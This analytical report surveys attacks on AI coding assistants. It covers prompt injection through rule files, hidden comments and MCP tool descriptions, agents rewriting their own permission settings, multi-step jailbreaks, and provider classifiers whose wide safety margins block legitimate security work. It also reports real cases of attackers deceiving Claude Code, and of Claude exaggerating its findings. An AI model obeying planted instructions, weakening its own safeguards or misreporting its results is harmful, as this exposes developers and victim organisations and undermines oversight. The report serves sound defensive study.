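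GitHub, Anthropic and Google could also have made unannounced changes to their system prompts, filters or models during the 12 weeks of testing. Such a change is unlikely to have created the gap, since it would have had to fall between the baselines and the full session for all four models. But because the services can change this way, the result describes them only as they were that spring.

Kumar and Maple sensibly withhold their exact wording and the harmful answers, but this makes the test difficult to repeat because other researchers must rely on their description. The risk could be greater than the test implies, since the first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges and Kumar and Maple didn't look for a shorter route.

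The paper says that the affected companies, both those behind the assistant and those behind the models, were notified. It doesn't say when, or report any reply or fix.

### What the proposed defences would cost

The first of Kumar and Maple's three proposals is to inspect the files an agent writes as well as its replies in chat. This was the most obviously missing check, since the harmful answers appeared in a file. The provider can do this because its model generates the text before the client saves it.

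Scanning is most likely to hurt people who have good reasons to keep harmful material in a project. Antivirus developers store malware samples, and moderation teams keep collections of abusive messages to test their filters. A scanner that checks only the file can't easily distinguish these from an attacker's work. Scanning also takes time, which matters most for code completion, where developers expect a suggestion almost immediately.

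A scanner would also have to recognise harm in technical language. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that restates a request in plain language, which safety training covers best, and then judges both versions. It detected 97% of attacks in their test. But attacks are rare, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 97% of those but also flags 1% of innocent sessions. It would flag about 100 innocent sessions for every malicious one it caught.

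Their second proposal is to judge the whole session instead of each message separately. This would help when the harm is spread over many steps, but it would require more computing, and some providers would have to keep or reprocess long histories that may contain a company's private code. A false alarm would also be more disruptive, because it could stop a developer after hours of legitimate work. Even seeing the whole session may not be enough, because Claude couldn't recover the user's purpose from the combined pieces in Ding and colleagues' test.

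The third is to watch for requests that justify harmful content by appealing to a score or benchmark. This would be a very poor signal on its own, since developers constantly ask agents to make tests pass or raise a model's accuracy. It would have to count only alongside sensitive content, and then it would most affect people who test AI systems for safety, because they need harmful examples to measure whether a model refuses them. An attacker could avoid detection by giving a different reason. Kumar and Maple accept that nobody has yet worked out how to catch this pattern without obstructing legitimate evaluation and security research.

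Simpler measures might reduce the risk. Saha and colleagues added an instruction telling agents to check the request and the project for possible harm before starting. It cut compliance with malicious tasks by 19 to 43 percentage points in four of the five models tested, but made almost no difference in Qwen3. They tried it only on malicious projects, so the test doesn't show how much legitimate work the instruction would block. Guo and colleagues had less success with safety reminders in *RedCode*, where most attacks still worked.

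Saha and colleagues also recommend that agent software preserve a refusal through later steps unless there is a recorded reason to override it. This would not affect most developers, but someone whose request the model had wrongly refused could no longer rely on the agent to reverse the refusal in a later step.

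## Where can the software on the developer's machine be attacked?

In most attacks on the client, the developer is the victim of prompt injection, not someone working against the provider like the user in Kumar and Maple's test. The injection misleads the model, and the client lets it do something that a better check would have stopped. Apex's redirection of Copilot traffic was an exception, because the developer altered the client on purpose. Since nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, vendors mostly repair the client's checks.

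Those checks have failed at four boundaries:

| Boundary | What the client trusted | Missing check | Kind of fix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project and rule files | Any text in the project | Who wrote the text | Limit what the agent can do after reading it | CVE-2025-61592 (Cursor) |
| The client's own settings | The agent's edits to files | Whether an edit weakens a safeguard | Require approval, or keep the settings out of the agent's reach | CVE-2025-53773 (Copilot) |
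| Outside tools | A tool the developer once approved | Whether the tool has changed since | Tie the approval to the tool's contents | CVE-2025-54136 (Cursor) |
| Ordinary editor features | Features older than the agent | Whether the agent set the feature off | Apply the agent's permissions to the feature | CVE-2025-54130 (Cursor) |

### Project files read as instructions

A coding agent has to read the project to be useful, so any file in it can carry a prompt injection. Rule files are a particular risk. They contain standing instructions for the assistant, such as how to name functions, and developers often download them from public collections. The model is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious line in a rule file is probably more likely to work than the same line on a web page.

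Cursor up to version 1.7 loaded a project's rule files automatically. According to Liu and colleagues (2026), who list this flaw as CVE-2025-61592, a malicious rule file could cause commands to run on the developer's machine if the settings were permissive. The editor Windsurf added file names to the model's prompt, so attackers could steal data by putting instructions in a file's name (CVE-2025-36730).

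Developers also download skills, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries. Anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill without a security review.

Some planted text is invisible to people. GitHub doesn't display comments written in HTML, the markup language of web pages, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report filed in July 2026 with Google's Gemini CLI project. The report looked ordinary to a maintainer, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the project's own agent to expose an access token.

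Hidden comments can be removed before the agent sees them, but some projects rely on them. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems in GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments, of which only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same task, and removing the comments would break this coordination. Removing them also wouldn't protect against visible instructions in a long rule file that the developer never reads.

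### Settings that the agent can change for itself

Clients often store their permissions in ordinary files, which coding agents are built to edit. If the agent can edit the file that sets which commands need approval, an attacker can use planted text to get it to remove the requirement and then run any command the attacker wants.

In 2025, Copilot had a flaw that let it change project files, including a file of editor settings, without the developer's approval, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. MITRE's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-53773*, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8. A researcher reported it on 29 June, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it internally, released a fix in August. Agents now need explicit approval to change security-relevant configuration files, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*. Liu and colleagues describe what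 seems to be the same flaw under a different number, CVE-2025-62222, so anyone checking whether they are protected should look up both.

This kind of fix depends on the client recognising every protected file. Cursor checked file names against a list of sensitive files, but the comparison was case-sensitive. Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalisation in file names, so an agent could overwrite a protected file by changing the capitals in its name. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) records that this could let an attacker run code. Cursor 1.7 fixed it by converting file paths to a standard form and ignoring capitals when comparing them, according to the security company Lakera. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, a flaw that let a link with a harmless name bypass similar checks in six products and lead to a sensitive file elsewhere.

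A safer design would keep these settings outside the folders the agent can write to and have the operating system enforce the limit. The client would then not have to anticipate every way of naming a file. However, developers like to store settings with the project so the whole team shares them.

### Connections to outside tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a company's database or Slack messages. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and gives the application a name and plain-language description of each one. The application passes these to the model, which decides when to use each tool. A configuration file lists the servers and, for those that run on the developer's machine, the command that starts each one. Anyone who can change this file can choose a program for the application to run.

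Cursor required approval before its agent edited an existing file of this kind, but not before it created a new one, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025). Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* describes how an attacker could exploit this flaw with a Slack message. If the developer had connected Cursor to Slack, the agent would read the message and change the configuration, and Cursor would run the new command before the developer could reject the edit. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

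Attackers could exploit CVE-2025-54136 without misleading the model. When a developer approved an MCP server, Cursor attached the approval to the server's name. A malicious contributor to a shared project could get a harmless server approved and later replace its command, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. The usual remedy is to record exactly what the developer approved and ask again if any of it changes. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3.

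An approved server can also mislead the model through its tool descriptions, an attack called tool poisoning. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports tests of four such attacks on seven MCP clients in November 2025. The attacks were designed to read sensitive files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a program.

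Cursor was vulnerable to all four attacks. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused to read the sensitive files, though Cline did run the downloaded program. Huang and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model these clients were using, Claude Sonnet 4.5, not to any check in the clients. None of the seven clients systematically scanned tool descriptions for hidden instructions, so a developer who switches models might lose the protection without noticing.

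Huang and colleagues tested Cursor with its default mix of models and most of the others with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cursor's poor results could have come from its client, its models or both.

### Ordinary editor features

Code editors have long been able to fetch files from the internet and start other programs, for example to check code for mistakes. These features were reasonably safe when a person controlled them. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of how adding an agent to an editor affects these features. The name comes from IDE (integrated development environment), a full-featured code editor.

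Over about six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable to several of the same attack chains.

Marzouk argues that the makers of these products left the underlying editor out of their security planning. They "treat their features as inherently safe" because the features have been there for years. But an agent can write the files that control those features, and an attacker can influence what it writes by planting text for it to read. The attacker can then trigger features that only the developer could use before. Suppose an editor automatically fetches any web address it finds in a certain type of file. If a misled agent writes private data into an address in such a file, the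 editor sends the data out without the agent running a command that needs approval.

Liu and colleagues list CVE-2025-54130, a flaw in Cursor, among those that let attackers run code, in this case by manipulating the editor's settings. The flaw overlaps with the problem of agents changing their own permissions, but the dangerous setting belongs to the editor and may have nothing to do with AI, so protecting only the agent's own settings would leave the flaw open.

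Hostile projects were a danger before agents existed, which is why editors have workspace trust. Agents can let an attacker cause harm with only a sentence in a document, where previously it took code or a configuration file. That sentence can also arrive after the developer has trusted the folder, for example from a web page or a chat message.

Many AI editors are built on VS Code, so they include features that their makers didn't write and may never have examined. The makers could require approval when something the agent wrote would make the editor contact a new address or start a program, or they could run those features inside the agent's sandbox. Either measure would sometimes interrupt harmless work, since editors use these features constantly.

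The same mistake in several products can receive several CVE numbers, so the number of flaws can overstate how many different mistakes Marzouk found. The count also doesn't show how often an attack would work, since many of the chains depend on first misleading the model. Marzouk now works at Microsoft, according to the podcast Resilient Cyber. The study covers editors that compete with Microsoft's, but Marzouk also found Microsoft's own Copilot vulnerable.

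### How often planted instructions work

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment with poisoned rule files in which 41% to 84% of attacks succeeded. The 314 harmful actions in the paper's test system, AIShellJack, came from an open-source library that security teams use to test their defences. They covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use, and ranged from gathering information about a computer to stealing passwords.

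The researchers described each action in neutral language and asked the assistant to reorganise a real project according to the poisoned rules. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 with its automatic choice of model on five projects. They then used one of those projects, written in TypeScript, to compare editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
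| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini.) Across the five projects, Cursor's automatic mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%.

The same model was much easier to mislead in Cursor than in Copilot, which suggests that the software around a model has a large effect. For example, the two editors may present rule files to the model differently. But the comparison used only one project, with one run of each test, so the exact differences are uncertain.

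The rates don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a typical developer. Liu and colleagues set both editors to run commands without asking for approval and assumed the developer had already imported the poisoned file. A developer who read each command before approving it would stop some of the attacks.

Requiring approval for commands wouldn't stop all of these attacks. In a further test of 314 attacks, the planted text contained instructions for Cursor to put the harmful action into the project's source code instead of running it directly. The resulting code contained the harmful pattern in 277 cases. This code would run the next time the developer ran the program, and few people would think of running a program as approving a command. To prevent this, the developer would also have to review the code or run the program in a sandbox.

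The definition of success was also generous, because AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if a command partly matched the expected one, even if the attack didn't finish. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the system had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, but that only 89.6% of those attacks had fully carried out the harmful action. Counting only completed attacks would lower the success rates by about a tenth, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

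The wording of the planted text had a bigger effect. Liu and colleagues repeated 20 of the attacks on Cursor without some of the phrasing that gave the instruction its authority. Successes fell from 15 to 1 in one reduced version and to 0 in another, so an attacker who wrote the same instruction carelessly might fail. But the researchers didn't try to disguise their instructions in any sophisticated way, so a skilled attacker might have done better.

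### Newer measurements

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of three studies that year to test newer models, examined whether the developer's request affects the risk. The researchers hid malicious code in 20 real projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four jobs. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached their server. Over 1,920 runs, attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time when Codex ran the project's tests, 24.9% when it set up the project, 14.8% when it added a feature and 8.6% when it fixed a bug.

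In *Your AI, My Shell*, by contrast, 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded whatever the developer asked for. The likely reason is that the attacker put the malicious material in a rule file, which Cursor found and used in every job, while malicious code in a test file does nothing until someone runs the tests.

For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues' figures overstate the danger the agent adds. A developer who ran those tests by hand would have run the malicious code too. The agent had a chance to notice the code, but it warned the user in only about 8% of test runs, compared with about 31% of set-up runs. Zhu and colleagues think Codex treated configuration files as something to inspect but test files as something to run.

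Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came too late. A client could fix this by halting the agent as soon as it gives a warning. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination. All the agents ran with full autonomy, so the study doesn't show how much approval prompts would have helped.

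*CARI* (2026) compared commercial products with mini-swe-agent, a simple agent, using attacks that reach the model while it works. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attacks succeeded on average 84.7% of the time in the simple agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 98.0% of the time in the simple agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Some attacks worked every time in both products, while attempts to change file permissions or add a key for remote access always failed. The failed attacks tended to use openly suspicious wording, so the products may have been responding to the wording more than to the danger.

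In the newest study, published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on the 43 attacks by strangers that their survey had found on GitHub. They gave the models imitation tools that recorded what each model tried to do. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. None of the attacks worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

That is far below 84%, but the problem may not have shrunk by that much. The attacks Nakibly and Babo studied were mostly in bug reports, which a model has less reason to obey than a rule file, and the attackers may not have tested them. The researchers also tested models with a short system prompt, not complete products, and looked only at each model's first response. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that projects use to sort reports, review code or run automated checks. Many of these agents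 run on servers, so attacks on them may put the project's access tokens at risk, but not the developer's laptop.

### How researchers find these flaws

Auditing a client by hand is the best way to find exactly which check is missing. The researcher works out which files the agent can write and which tools it can call, then looks for anything the client or the editor will act on without asking the user. Marzouk's study depended on understanding how old features interact with new agents. Manual auditing takes time and skill, and it usually shows that an attack is possible without measuring how often it works.

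Automated tests such as AIShellJack can measure how often attacks succeed, and researchers can repeat them when a vendor releases a new version. But they only find weaknesses their designers thought to test for. AIShellJack ran on Linux, where file names that differ only in capitals normally refer to different files, so it would probably have missed CVE-2025-59944 even if its attacks had included a suitable file name.

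Testing a flaw found in one product on others helps to distinguish one company's slip from an industry-wide mistake. For example, Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a missing version check that affected Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. Another team tested three standard browser protections in five products and found that each product broke one of them, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

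To find attacks already in circulation, Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub posts for phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 candidates they checked by hand, 116 were false alarms, including ordinary English and security researchers discussing attacks. They got better results by searching for text that GitHub hides from readers, using AI models to pick out the messages aimed at agents, and checking those by hand. This method can't find attacks written in visible text.

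## How do providers guard the hosted model?

Fixing a client can't stop a developer from trying to make the hosted model write malware, so providers rely on safeguards on their own servers. Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with several layers of safeguards, including safety training, classifiers, controls on who gets access, and monitoring afterwards. This approach, called defence in depth, doesn't require any single layer to be perfect if another is likely to stop what it misses.

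### Safety training

Safety training is less reliable for code, partly because technical instructions can hide a harmful purpose (Xu, Feng and colleagues, *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*). The model may also put finishing the job ahead of refusing.

A separate classifier only has to classify text as harmful or harmless, without also completing the user's task, although technical language can cause it to make mistakes too.

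### How the classifiers developed

In early 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, which it trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

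Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American and British government AI institutes attacked several versions of its safeguards, with access to unprotected models and the classifiers' scores. The testers found that certain false annotations made early classifiers miss an attack entirely, and Anthropic patched this flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful conversation to avoid detection. Anthropic redesigned the system in response, because patching that one jailbreak would have left similar ones open.

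Anthropic's early system judged the request and the answer separately. An attacker could therefore split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, for example across a codebase, or get the model to answer in disguised terms. Anthropic replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the request and answer together. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but increased computing costs by 50%.

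Anthropic then added a probe that needs much less computing than the classifier. The probe, similar to the detector that Kwon trained on a model's internal activity, screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the classifier. For example, if a check adds 50% to the computing for an exchange but runs on only 2% of exchanges, it adds 1% overall. Anthropic can also tolerate more false alarms from the probe, since each one uses a little computing and the user never notices.

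Anthropic reports that testers made 198,000 attempts to break the finished system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The company also reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and adds about 1% to computing costs. The cost varies between models, and in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at close to 5% of the cost of running some of them, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

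These are Anthropic's own figures, from classifiers designed mainly for questions about weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but security professionals write attack code every day.

### Where to draw the line in cybersecurity

For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
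| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
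| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, working out how a piece of malware operates | Allow |

The text of a request often doesn't show which category it belongs in. An attack on a company's network may be a crime or a test that the company paid for. An analyst's question about how a piece of malware works is benign, but a request for help with a bug in the same malware is prohibited. The line between high and low risk also moves whenever a competitor releases a model that can find more flaws.

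Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking some requests that it expects to be harmless. It calls this the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier will usually unblock a request in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

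Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests about security, 100 of them from attackers. The classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, and the provider chooses a threshold above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold widens the margin:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 80 | 98 |
| Attackers' requests missed | 20 | 2 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 999 (1%) | 7,992 (8%) |

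The wide margin stops 18 more of the attackers' requests but blocks 6,993 more legitimate ones, or about 390 for each additional attacker request stopped. Using it makes sense only if missing one attacker's request does at least 390 times as much harm as blocking one legitimate request. That could easily be true for a ransomware request but probably isn't for a request to scan a public website. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier, since moving the threshold can't do it.

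Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A classifier that it added after the model's suspension in June 2026 flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed that the classifier intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US calls a similar figure a false-positive rate, but that term refers to the share of harmless requests that are wrongly blocked, not the share of all sessions with an intervention. An average over all users is also a poor guide to how the classifier affects security professionals, whose work is full of terms that can trigger it. The same practitioner found that legitimate security prompts triggered it much more often than the reported figure. Anthropic described the safeguards as "still stricter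 than would be ideal", according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

Some evidence suggests that this strictness works. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. In Anthropic's internal test, the classifiers prevented any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them.

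Attacks on most leading models also succeed less often with a single message than in a longer conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared the two on 15 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with one message and 11.16% with several. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 2.74% and 24.68%. Both models are older than Fable 5, but coding agents work in long sessions, so the single-message result for Fable 5 may overstate how well it resists attacks.

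### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A false alarm is then less disruptive, because a developer with a harmless question still gets an answer. This would make the wide margin in the example above easier to justify.

Telling users that the model has changed matters for code, because a developer who doesn't know may waste time looking for another reason why its work got worse. Anthropic initially hid a different safeguard in Fable 5, one that covered requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints, it made that safeguard visible and apologised, according to Fortune (2026).

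Falling back to a weaker model removes only the abilities that the weaker model lacks. This helps when someone is looking for a flaw that only the best models can find, but it does little against simple spyware, which many models can write. In that case, the protection depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

### Access for vetted professionals

Providers can also handle dual-use requests by checking the person instead of the text. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A professional penetration tester with access could do work that Fable 5 would block.

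Vetting establishes who holds an account but can't guarantee how they will use it. A dishonest employee or a thief with a partner's login would face fewer safeguards than an ordinary user. The system also favours organisations Anthropic already knows, while an independent researcher with an equally good reason to write an exploit has to use the restricted model.

OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 and says it is working with the US government on a repeatable process for releasing future models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

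### Monitoring and account bans

Monitoring can catch misuse spread across separate sessions, which a classifier that reads one exchange at a time would probably miss. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's policy is to keep data from these models for 30 days, and some of it for longer. The policy's stated aims include catching new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and reducing false alarms.

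Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and it works after the event, so the user may already have a working program by the time an analyst recognises a pattern. It is more useful for stopping the next attempt and for training better classifiers.

A provider can close the accounts of people it catches misusing its model. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people and groups whose misuse of Claude it had identified and disrupted over the previous months, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026). A ban can interrupt a long operation, but it can't recover code the attacker has already saved, and the attacker may open another account or move to a provider with weaker safeguards.

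### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested how much the choice of provider matters. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They ran 1,500 combinations against each model, 1,000 random and 500 from an experienced tester.

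The test set had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped the weak combinations. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

| Model | Found by random search | Found by the expert | Total | Average cost to find one at random |
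|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

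The totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If it missed successes equally often everywhere, a combination would have had to work on nearly every request to reach the 75% mark.

They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, and Anthropic found that certain disguises cut Claude's score on a difficult science test from 74% to as low as 32%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

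The zeros are impressive, but they don't show that the two models are secure. By the rule of three, finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 successes in 100 million combinations. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken every leading model it tried, although the attacks had become much harder.

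### From models to coding products

FAR.AI tested models rather than the coding products built on them. It sent each request directly to the model, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and used no agent software. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent usually makes it more likely to comply.

Models that had almost never given harmful answers in direct chat gave them every time in Kumar and Maple's long Copilot session. None of those models was Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so this doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, but a model's rank on direct requests may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a long coding session.

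In September 2026, FAR.AI researchers attacked Qoder CLI, a command-line coding agent, through the memory it keeps about a project. They got it to comply with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. The test covered only one product and a small set of requests.

Products that offer several companies' models have another problem, because the model provider's safeguards change when a developer switches models. GitHub and Microsoft can apply the same Copilot filters to everyone, but whatever Copilot filters were active in Kumar and Maple's test didn't stop the long session.

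Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. They argue that other companies could copy these methods cheaply. Their recommendations include monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, which can reveal harmful intent even when the final answer is disguised, and using filters that decode hidden text and consider the whole conversation. Both filter features would be useful for code.

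### Later results

Rankings change quickly as companies release new models. F5, which sells security products, publishes a security index called CASI in which higher scores are better. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* reports that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 and Grok 4.5 came last with 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with 93.31, which suggests a large improvement. F5's index and FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks measure different things.

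Other models remain easier to misuse. A government evaluation published by NIST found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from helping to develop exploits as an agent, though it was much less capable at this than the leading models. In November FAR.AI reported that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack. But when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Apex's first Copilot finding relied on the same weakness.

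### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports. The training delay in that headline is a separate measure to give staff more time for security and alignment work.

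Anthropic decided that its safeguards weren't good enough even though its model had resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. The harm from a missed attack grows with the model's abilities, so an error rate that is acceptable for Fable 5 may be too high for its successor. Anthropic could widen the safety margin again, but that would block more legitimate work. Waiting for better classifiers would avoid some of this blocking, but it is expensive for Anthropic, which had listed on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. Amodei acknowledged that holding back models had caused "costly delays".

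## Have jailbroken code assistants been used in real attacks?

Criminals and spies have used code assistants against real organisations since at least the summer of 2025. In the two best-documented cases, the attackers got past the model's refusals mainly by lying about who they were. Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers on their own accounts or test projects. Nakibly and Babo did find real attacks on GitHub, but they measured their success rates in their own tests.

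Misuse doesn't always require a jailbreak, because a criminal also needs ordinary programming help that no safeguard would refuse.

### Data extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

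Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during the break-ins and disguised malware to evade antivirus software. It also analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

In the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, the criminal falsely claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. Nothing in the conversation could prove or disprove this, and there was no check for evidence that the organisations under attack had given permission.

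Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners. It didn't explain how it first noticed the operation or estimate how much of the work Claude did. The ransom notes and instructions Anthropic published are simulated examples, so outsiders can't examine the originals.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

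In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although some news coverage described all 30 organisations as breached.

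The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The attacks are a real example of harm spread over many steps, which researchers had proposed as one reason coding agents fail to refuse.

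Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

That percentage leaves out the work of building the software that ran the campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said it took a lot of human labour, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without the model. The model seems to have saved a lot of work, but only for a group that already had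 the skill to organise the campaign.

Claude also made the attackers' work harder by exaggerating its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

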